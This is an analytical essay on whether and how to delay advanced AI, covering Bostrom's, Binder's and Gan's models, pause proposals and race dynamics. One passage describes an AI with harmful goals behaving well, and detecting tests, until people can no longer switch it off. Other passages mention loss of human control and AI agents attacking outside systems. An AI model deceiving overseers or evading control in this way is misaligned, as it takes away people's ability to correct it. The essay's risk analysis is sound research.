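Suppose AI brings a gain of 1 per period, but there is a 30 per cent chance that it also does harm of 4 per period. If people can learn nothing from using it, they should not use it, because the expected result is 1 − 0.3 × 4, a loss of 0.2 per period. But if they can withdraw AI after the first period, using it everywhere brings an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period and an expected gain of 0.7 in the second, since there is a 70 per cent chance that it proves harmless and they keep it. The expected total is a gain of 0.5. With the chance to learn, they should try AI if the chance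 of harm is below 40 per cent, rather than 25 per cent.

If AI cannot be withdrawn, people should use it in only some places at first, so that they can learn about the harm before deciding whether to use it more widely. The table shows how widely they should use AI in the first period. It assumes that a laboratory would catch half of the harmful technologies, and it ignores discounting.

| How people learn | Can they withdraw AI? | Use at a 20% chance of harm | Use at a 27% chance of harm |
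|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | Everywhere | Nowhere |
| From use | Yes | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| From use | No | 67% | 45% |
| In a laboratory | Yes | Everywhere | Nowhere |
| In a laboratory | No | Nowhere | Nowhere |

(In this example, the formulas in Gans's 2024 draft would put the 40 per cent limit at 67 per cent, because of a sign error. They also put the highest risk at which a partial, irreversible trial is worthwhile at 33 per cent, when it is about 29 per cent.)

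In the table, the chance to learn can favour either waiting or going ahead. When people learn in the laboratory and cannot withdraw AI once it is in use, they delay, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. At a 27 per cent risk, learning from use leads people to try AI sooner than they otherwise would. At a 20 per cent risk, however, it makes them more careful if they cannot withdraw AI, because without learning they would have used it everywhere at once.

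Gans also recommends keeping different designs of AI in development, so that people can switch if the leading one turns out to be harmful. He uses nuclear power as a warning, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactors and the industry kept building on that choice instead of looking for the safest design.

Small trials are a compromise between waiting and going ahead. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator decide whether to release an AI system immediately or test it first in a controlled trial. If the system is tested, the regulator then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that taxing the expected harm would work less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what developers really expect.

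### Does the first disaster leave anyone to learn from it?

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might help people learn, and suggest experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work. Gans accepts that irreversible harm is a reason for caution. But people in both models survive the disaster, and much of the result depends on what they do afterwards. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are harms that people can observe while the damage is still limited and then try to reduce.

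If the harm is extinction, a full trial of AI is the same as going ahead, because people survive to learn the result only if AI was safe. At a 10 per cent risk, the trial is worth 6.3 on the earlier scale. Adopting AI sector by sector may not help either. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster harms only the sectors that use AI, but an AI system that could kill everyone might do so from a single company's computers.

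Using AI can still teach people about a fatal danger if dangerous systems usually do some limited harm first. Suppose half of them do so early enough for people to withdraw them permanently. Going ahead and watching carefully then works like a test that catches half of the dangerous systems, but without the delay. This approach is worth 6.6 at a 10 per cent risk, ignoring the limited harm. People should then wait for a perfect test only if the loss from the delay is less than 0.3.

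At a 20 per cent risk, going ahead and watching is better than a permanent stop only if more than a third of dangerous systems would give such a warning. The choice between learning by waiting and learning by using AI therefore depends largely on whether small, recoverable harms come before a large one. It is reasonable to side with Gans only if one expects many small accidents before an irrecoverable one.

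People recovered from the break-ins that AI agents carried out in 2026, which is some evidence that harm from AI comes in small doses. But a warning is useful only if it leads people to fix the problem. A company that makes billions from an AI system, or a government that depends on it, may keep using it after a repair that only hides the problem.

Small harms are also a poor guide to large ones if the tail is fat. Conte and Kelly compare the intensity of hurricanes, which they take to be thin-tailed, with the damage hurricanes do, which they take to be fat-tailed. The most intense hurricane on record, measured by central air pressure, beat the previous record by only about 1 per cent. Katrina, the most damaging hurricane since 1980, did 10 per cent more damage than the second most damaging, which did 44 per cent more than the third.

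With a fat tail, people should expect the next record loss to be much larger than the last. If losses ten times as large are about 32 times less likely, the next record will be three times the old one on average. For losses short of extinction, people could therefore learn from a long series of small AI accidents how often accidents happen and still be badly prepared for the worst one.

### Catastrophes that give no warning

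People might know that the climate is close to an abrupt shift without knowing how large the shift would be. *What happens on the fat-tail of high climate sensitivity?*, the summary of a 2021 talk, explains that a very sensitive climate is generally close to such a shift. The shift could be fairly small, such as the loss of Arctic sea ice, or enormous, such as the loss of the low clouds that help to cool the planet.

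There might be no warning that an AI catastrophe was near. A system with harmful goals could avoid being switched off by behaving well until people could no longer stop it. Years of good behaviour would then be no evidence of safety, because a safe system would behave the same way. If the chance that the system is dangerous was 10 per cent at the start, it would still be 10 per cent after 20 quiet years. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that a disaster can strike in any year, it would fall to about 4 per cent.

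This possibility weakens both models. People would not learn from using such a system, or from keeping it in a laboratory if it could tell that it was being tested. They would need a method that does not rely on the system's behaviour, such as examining its internal workings to find out what goals it has. If a pause gave researchers time to develop such a method, it would be worth about as much as the perfect test. If they had no realistic chance of developing one, people would face the original choice again, and would go ahead if the risk were 10 per cent and stop if it were 20.

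Advocates of a pause can reply that people could use existing systems widely and learn from their mistakes, as Gans recommends, while staying safe by building nothing more powerful. This would work well if stronger systems failed in much the same ways as weaker ones. But the main fear is about systems that can do what no existing system can, such as escape human control for good. Researchers may learn little about such systems from today's AI, and they cannot test one until somebody builds it.

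## How long a delay is worth its cost?

Safety research gives people a reason to wait that is separate from testing, because research can make an AI system safer, while a test can only measure how dangerous it is. How long they should wait depends on how fast the research lowers the risk and on what they lose in the meantime.

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a minimal model of this trade-off, which Bostrom and Gan both cite. Until people launch superintelligence, humanity faces a yearly risk of extinction from other causes, called the background hazard. The launch causes extinction with probability q, and a successful launch removes the other dangers. Each year of waiting exposes humanity to another year of background hazard but gives safety research time to lower q. Humanity's chance of surviving is highest if people wait while the yearly percentage increase in the probability of a successful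 launch, 1 − q, is greater than the background hazard, and launch when the two are equal.

Suppose a year of research would lower q from 10 to 9 per cent. The chance of success rises from 90 to 91 per cent, a gain of 1.1 per cent, so people should wait unless the background hazard is above 1.1 per cent a year. If q keeps falling at a steady rate r, and the background hazard is b, the two become equal when

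q = b/(b + r).

With b at 0.1 per cent a year and r at 10 per cent, people should launch once q falls to about 1 per cent. With b at 1 per cent, they should launch at 9 per cent. A government that fears its own destruction in a war may therefore accept a risk that is far too high for humanity as a whole. Safety research could even backfire. If someone published a technique that lowered the risk from 15 to 8 per cent, such a government might launch at once, even though everyone else would be better off waiting for 1 per cent.

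If the background hazard never falls below some positive rate, humanity is certain to die out eventually, so in this model people should eventually launch superintelligence, however dangerous the launch is. That counts against a stop only for someone who cares solely about the very long run and thinks only superintelligence can lower the hazard. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would still have an even chance of surviving almost 700 years.

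### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom asks the same question on behalf of people alive now. Their background hazard is much higher because disease and old age will kill them even if humanity survives. He therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy if

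(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that q can be as high as 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. As in Jones's model with halved mortality, the gain in years of life does most of the work.

The 97 per cent applies only if people must launch now or never. If they can wait while safety research lowers the risk, they should usually launch at a much lower one. Bostrom treats the death rate as constant, at 1/40 a year before the launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 after it (m₁). The best moment to launch is then when

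q = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table applies this formula to several rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Delay if the risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
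| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Most of the worthwhile delays are shorter than ten years. The longest come when research progresses at a moderate pace, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is very high, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. If research achieves nothing, people should launch immediately at any risk below 97 per cent and never launch at a higher one. At 99 per cent, for example, launching would cut their life expectancy from 40 years to 14.

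These delays are probably too short, because they assume a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. If safety research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year and the death rate stays at 0.8 per cent, people should wait until the risk falls to about 12 per cent, rather than the 32 per cent that a death rate of 1/40 implies. The right threshold is between these two figures, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

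### How much the assumptions matter

Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which makes the extra centuries of life count for much less, while an early death still counts almost in full. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls each year by 5 per cent of its current level, discounting lengthens the best delay from 9 years to 15 and lowers the risk at launch from 32 per cent to 23 per cent.

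If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, they lose more by waiting and should launch after 6 years, at a risk of 37 per cent. But even if life after the launch were infinitely good, they should not launch at a risk above 52 per cent, because they would want to maximize their chance of living to enjoy it.

People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom models this with the kind of formula economists use for consumption, and takes a curvature of 0.26 from research on health. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35. This alone would lower the 97 per cent limit only to 93 per cent. In Bostrom's timing model, the diminishing value of extra years lengthens the best delays but does not dramatically reduce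 the risk at which people should launch.

A medical breakthrough that did not depend on superintelligence would change the answer more. If people expected the death rate from ageing to fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for AI to become safer, and fewer of them would die than in ten years at today's rates. Bostrom thinks a dramatic change in the death rate just before superintelligence arrives is more likely to be a rise, for instance because of new biological weapons, which would favour a shorter wait.

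### Early or late?

The rate of safety progress may also change. Bostrom expects moderate progress until researchers have a system that is ready to become superintelligence, then a burst of rapid progress over weeks or months once they can examine it and use it to help with their work. He expects another year or so of fairly fast progress after that, then slower progress once the easy problems are solved.

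If he is right, the best time for a pause is after developers have built the system but before they fully deploy it. In most of his scenarios, it should last from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, it is even better to speed up development to reach the burst of safety progress sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a leading developer could best manage the pause by using up its own lead, because the pause would then end by itself when a competitor caught up.

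Bostrom also lets researchers test the system during the pause. They start out believing the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, with an average of 50 per cent. The system's chance of failing each test equals its risk. Leaving aside any safety progress, one pass lowers the average estimate from 50 to 20 per cent, and one failure raises it to 80 per cent. Such tests are good at identifying very risky systems but cannot reliably distinguish a risk of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent.

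With tests, people don't have to choose a launch date in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which always leaves them better off on average. But like the tests discussed earlier, these don't help if a dangerous system can detect that it is being tested.

### Whose lives and whose consent?

Bostrom's short delays depend on counting only people alive today. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this choice striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to establish the moral importance of future generations. He also objects that the calculation counts people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences, such as a wish for humanity to continue.

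Even a modest concern for the future makes a large difference to how long a delay is worthwhile, as in the earlier example of a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year.

| What people care about | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only the life expectancy of people alive today | 9 years | 32% |
| The same, but they would give up a tenth of it for future generations | 22 years | 16% |
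| Only humanity's survival, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year | 64 years | 2% |

By the end of a 64-year delay, most people alive today would be dead. Bostrom's and Binder's calculations differ mainly in how they weigh this, and better estimates of the risk would not resolve that difference.

Critics also point out that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Almost anyone would refuse to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet for anyone who cares at all about future generations, the gamble is worse, because there would probably be no future generations.

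Bostrom has replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He thinks its moral outlook may be one part of a more plausible view, but does not endorse it as the whole truth. He adds that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Critics answer that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

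Häggström's other main objection concerns consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he would not require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper, but he warns that his calculations do not by themselves support any policy.

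The people whose consent Häggström wants also have conflicting interests. With the same starting risk of 50 per cent, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a safer one. That holds only if the new medicine reaches them. He rejects the opposite view, that a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little, because people would no longer spend those years in poor health.

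### Danger that builds up with time

A delay also exposes people to dangers that already exist. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this to argue that faster technological progress often makes humanity safer in the long run. Their argument depends on the earlier distinction between state risk and step risk.

With state risk, moving twice as fast halves the time people spend at each level and so halves the danger that accumulates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year for 10 years and 2 per cent a year for the next 20, and is then safe. The total chance of catastrophe is 36 per cent. Doubling the speed cuts it to 20 per cent, even though the most dangerous period begins sooner.

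If people instead stopped for good at the first level, they would be safer for about 90 years. After that, the total risk would pass 36 per cent and keep rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a return to the technology of 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if history repeated itself often enough, a standoff would presumably end in disaster.

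Faster progress helps in this way only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest it might, because richer people accept less risk, as in Jones's first model, and so spend more on safety. The hazard would then first rise and then fall as the economy grew, as some kinds of pollution have. In a 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

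With step risk, each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, so developing it sooner changes only the date of the danger, and never developing it avoids the danger. In a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard would drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. That would be true if all the risk were step risk, but existing nuclear weapons would still pose a risk.

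The argument for speed also depends on all technologies advancing together, including those that protect people. If only the dangerous ones speed up, humanity's chance of survival can fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves with time, however fast other technology advances. Humanity has some chance of surviving if that other technology advances slowly, but none if it advances fast enough to outpace the protection.

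AI may be closer to that example than to balanced growth, since companies can add computing power much faster than researchers can learn to control what it produces. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) therefore favours delaying superintelligence while speeding up technologies that protect against other dangers. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* points out that stopping is not automatically safe, but this does not show that continuing is safer.

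### What safety research would have to achieve

Slowing AI down without making it safer can increase the total risk, because people spend longer exposed to each dangerous model. Gan shows how large this effect could be. His model covers the period between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. A lab divides its computing power among three uses: serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. The hazard at any time is

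hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. The state risk comes from the model in use and the step risk from each gain in capability. Every time S grows by 0.69, both kinds of risk halve, for the current model and all later ones.

The main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Gan then chooses a value for the productivity of safety research that matches the group's guess that a system of risk limits would lower the chance of losing control from 75 to 40 per cent. At this central value, a month of safety research at the lab's usual level of effort removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

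All these numbers are judgments rather than estimates, and nobody has measured safety productivity in this way. The 75 per cent figure is also far above the medians of 5 and 10 per cent from surveys of AI researchers. The results are useful mainly for showing what would follow if the assumptions were right.

In the scenario, a regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 5 per cent a month and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state risk would be 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it nearly six times. Because of diminishing returns, using all the lab's computing power for safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast. Each halving then takes 2.9 months, and the whole task takes 17.2 months.

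The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12, so it could still finish in time if safety productivity were only 17.2/30, or 57 per cent, of the central value. That is why no rule can keep both promises below that level. Even this threshold is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the AI.

Gan also finds a plan that keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 of the central value. For the first 12 months, the lab does only safety research. By then, its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the other seven-eighths for more safety research. If safety productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the central value, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

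At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the central case. Over five years, customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the AI services they would otherwise have had. The loss comes early, because they get no services for the first 30 months. If the transition would have taken 36 months at full speed, they would get nothing for 48 months, and the five-year loss would be 43 per cent. Gan's measure of services has no separate term for deaths that earlier medical progress might prevent, which Bostrom treats as the main harm from delay.

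Better evidence about safety productivity would reduce the loss from delay. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the central value could shorten safety research to 7.5 months, losing 4.1 per cent of five-year services. If productivity were exactly at the central value, the risk would again be about 8 per cent.

A lab that ran at the cap for all 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan's chance of catastrophe is much lower because safety research keeps the hazard well below the cap for most of that time.

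Two other rules raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research does nothing. One reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which cuts the share left for making AI more capable from 50 per cent to 7.7 per cent. The other makes the lab do its research with AI models that are 21 months old. In that case, the first rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points and the second by 16.8. The second does more harm because it slows the lab most near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

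### Does it matter when the delay comes?

In Gan's model, each extra month of a pause removes a share of the hazard still ahead, and the month is worthwhile if that reduction is greater than the hazard of staying with the current AI model for that month. At the start of the central scenario, the first month of a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. By month 16, a pause raises that chance, because the current AI model is already very dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

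Gan's results seem to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. In the central scenario, a 12-month pause at the start is best and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 per cent, provided that the lab moves its research effort into safety. Delaying the pause helps appreciably only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and early knowledge also becomes outdated. If safety productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is month 9, but the risk is still 27 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a pause at the start.

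Pausing somewhat too early therefore has little downside in this model, while pausing too late can increase the danger. Bostrom could reply that the burst of progress he expects would be much larger than a tripling. But someone who relies on that burst also needs to be confident of noticing the right moment to pause, even though half of the capability gains in Gan's scenario arrive in the last three months.

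### Compute overhang

A pause may delay AI by less than its own length. If companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms during the pause, they can develop AI much faster when it ends. People call this stored-up potential an overhang, or a compute overhang when it consists of computing power.

In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. After a 12-month pause at the start, a lab that returns to its usual research effort does in about 11 months the work that would otherwise have taken 18, so it finishes only 5 months late.

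A pause can make people safer even if they learn nothing during it. They spend an extra year with a fairly weak model but less time with the dangerous ones that follow. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points when safety research has no effect. If the pause starts after about month 13, it raises the risk.

This result assumes that the step risk depends only on how far AI advances, not on how fast. A sudden jump could easily be more dangerous than the same progress spread over a year, because people would have less time to notice mistakes and adapt. Bostrom lists an overhang among 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary consumer computers, by which point nobody could control it.

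A regulator can limit the overhang by continuing to restrict computing power after the pause, but a pause that just expires does not limit it. Gan's plan of doing safety research first includes such a restriction, because the lab repeats the original path at its original speed and uses the extra chips for safety.

### What a year has to buy

A delay is justified if the launch risk falls fast enough to make up for what people lose by waiting. The table shows how many percentage points the risk has to fall during a one-year delay, at three levels of risk. It uses the formulas from Binder's and Bostrom's models, without discounting.

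| Who counts | Hazard of waiting, per year | Fall needed at a 1% risk | Fall needed at a 10% risk | Fall needed at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.09 points | 0.05 points |
| People alive today, at the current death rate | 0.8% | 0.7 points | 0.6 points | 0.3 points |
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | More than the whole risk | 2.2 points | 1.2 points |

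These figures exclude the danger from AI systems already in use. In Gan's pessimistic scenario, that danger starts at almost 3 per cent a year, more than any hazard in the table, and grows as AI becomes more capable.

A halt is not worthwhile in any row of the table if nobody makes AI safer and no other protection improves during it. If safety research continues, the answer depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent. If a year of research would lower it by one percentage point, the delay is worthwhile for people alive today, given the current death rate. If the research would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, the delay would do them more harm than good, though it would still be barely worthwhile for humanity as a whole.

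## How do a stop, a pause and managed deployment compare in practice?

The calculations about delay assume that people who decide to wait can make everyone else wait too. In practice, a company or country may refuse, cheat or change its mind. By the end of 2026, advocates of each policy had published proposals that deal with this problem in different ways.

### The proposals and the reasons for them

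Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor large collections of AI chips and ban the training of more capable models. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations, well below what frontier models use, and would monitor clusters of more than 16 advanced chips. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Yudkowsky and Soares think other countries should be ready to destroy an illegal data centre if the country that built it refuses to close it, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, whoever builds it.

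The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a pause. It would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The call itself is one sentence long and leaves open who would enforce the ban.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is much more specific. It offers the American government four rules, starting with the easiest to set up:

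1. a temporary pause, during which companies could use all their computing power only to serve customers;
2. minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for making AI more capable;
3. a time lag, so that companies could use AI in their research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier;
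4. a cap on risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group prefers the fourth rule if a government can run it well, because a company could advance whenever it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer designs. But companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

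The group calls the 1 per cent cap "enormously high". If three companies ran at the cap, the total risk would reach 42 per cent after 18 months and 60 per cent after 30. Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept a risk of at most 4.9 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth. The group chose the 1 per cent cap as an example of what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China. Its more ambitious plan, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through international agreement.

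Amodei argues for pacing in three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had then. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because a large group of AI agents had attacked outside systems during a test.

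In his second essay, Amodei proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and permanent evaluators inside companies, and prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He opposes a stop because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous, but does not trust the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

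Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make the case for managed deployment. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will adapt to it slowly, which will limit the speed of its effects. They would reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. If they are right, slow adaptation will give society some of the time that advocates of a pause want, without holding AI back. Their argument is weaker for an AI system that does harm without anyone adopting it.

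### What people would give up

A pause need not reduce the AI services that people already have. In the scenario from the previous section, Gan assumes that a company at full speed devotes 45 per cent of its computing power to customers. Under the AI Futures Project's first rule, the company would devote all of its computing power to customers, more than doubling their supply. People would lose the better models that the other 55 per cent would have produced.

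Under a stop, that loss grows every year. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent and counts only the deaths of people alive today. A stop that removed the whole risk would save 400 million of them on average. But about 62 million people die each year, so if AI would otherwise have prevented every death, then after six and a half years the stop would have led to more deaths than it prevented. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths, reaching that point would take several decades.

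Someone who shares MIRI's view that extinction is the likely result could accept a stop of several decades, even if AI would have prevented every death. To accept the same stop, someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent must either expect little medical benefit from AI or care strongly about future generations. Otherwise, they should prefer a pause of a few years, provided that safety researchers use the time well.

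### Why companies that want to slow down keep racing

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who similarly hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. But a company that slows down alone may lose its market and barely reduce the danger.

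Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how strong this pressure could be. Three companies race through an 18-month transition with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, as in his other models. He values a month's delay by how much the total hazard would fall if all three waited.

If the companies decide together, they should wait as long as each month of delay lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A company that decides alone can lower only its own third of the hazard, so its threshold is 0.75 points. The risk of losing the market to a rival that finishes first raises that threshold to 8.3 points. The table shows what different rules would achieve.

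| Rule | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each company chooses its own speed | 75% |
| One company slows to the best common pace and the others respond | 57% |
| All companies spend 25% of their computing power on safety, with no speed limit | 54% |
| A common speed limit that delays AI by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common speed limit with no maximum delay | 6% |

When one of the three companies slows down alone, the other two slow down only a little, so the risk falls about a quarter as much as it would under a rule for all three. Requiring more safety research also works less well than one might expect, because each company responds by moving computing power from serving customers to making AI more capable.

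In the last row, the transition has to take 69 months instead of 18. The 12-month limit does much worse partly because the companies keep spending only 5 per cent of their computing power on safety. In the previous section, a 12-month pause lowered the risk to 15 per cent because the lab moved its research effort into safety. How companies use the computing power they free up can therefore matter as much as the length of the delay.

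Gan set the strength of commercial competition so that the companies in the model would race at full speed. The model can therefore estimate how much a common rule might help if real companies raced, but not whether they would. Even with a lower starting risk of 25 per cent at full speed, a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8 per cent in the model.

In the model, companies would also slow to the common pace if they published all their findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In reality, they might keep some research secret, and the published findings would reach foreign rivals.

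### Could companies slow down without a government?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that choose how fast to advance their AI. Safety improves at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the companies' maximum speed. A disaster that ends both companies' profits can occur only when the leading model is more advanced than safety allows.

Suppose a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits by α a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by β. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety by moving at a fraction g of full speed. When the hazard of racing is constant, they can sustain a joint slowdown only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). But if one company is sure to race, the other would give up (1 − g)α by slowing down, so it races too unless the hazard is higher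 than that amount.

Suppose α is 20 per cent, β is 10 per cent and g is one half (these numbers are invented). The companies cannot sustain a slowdown if the hazard is below 5 per cent a year. Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 10 per cent, racing no matter what is no longer a stable outcome.

These limits are high because the companies count only their own profits. They would race at a hazard of 4 per cent a year, although Jones's planner would refuse to turn on an AI that offered 10 per cent growth at that hazard, whatever the value of γ. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would cooperate more easily if they also counted society's losses, which liability rules might make them do.

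Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Companies often have stronger models internally than they have released, so a company may discover too late that a rival has broken an agreement. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15 per cent, a slowdown at a hazard of 6 per cent holds only if the companies learn of each other's progress within about two years. At a hazard of 5.5 per cent, they have to learn of it within about one year.

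In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that only development is dangerous and that a company that stops cannot restart. If companies see immediately when a rival stops, and trust it to act rationally, the race ends at a limited level of technology. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. But when trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

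Some evidence from people also supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. The results suggest that participants made unsafe choices partly because they feared falling behind, and not just because they liked risk. A game is only a rough guide to what a company with billions of dollars at stake would do.

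### If a rival country does not comply

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China in AI, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. The US government could therefore slow American companies for a while without losing the lead, and could use the time to improve security so that a rival could steal less.

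*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) puts these estimates into a model of two countries. If both race, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader pauses alone for 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent, and if both pause for 12 months, it falls to 27 per cent. An agreement therefore adds very little to a 12-month pause. Its main advantage is allowing a longer pause, and after a joint pause of 24 months the risk is 7 per cent.

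But these results hold only if the first country to complete the transition also ends the danger from the other country's AI, for instance by developing a defence. Otherwise, a joint 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79 per cent, because the less careful country still has to complete its dangerous transition. A pause alone would then achieve almost nothing, so the agreement would also have to make the less careful country's later development safer.

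The risk also depends on which domestic rule a country chooses. In the model, if the other country keeps racing, the AI Futures Project's risk cap raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and its time lag for research models raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the race, so the rival can catch up when AI is most dangerous. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. They lower the risk to 41 per cent if companies use 5 per cent of their computing power to make AI more capable and 25 per cent for safety.

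This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that time gained late in the transition is the most valuable. The group could reply that it would relax the cap if China sped up, an adjustment Gan's calculation does not allow. Even so, a rule that looks best for one country can be the worst for the world if nobody adjusts it.

### How long can an agreement last?

An agreement between rivals also has to make secret cheating unattractive. In Gan's main example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other side does not discover this in time to respond. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 per cent.

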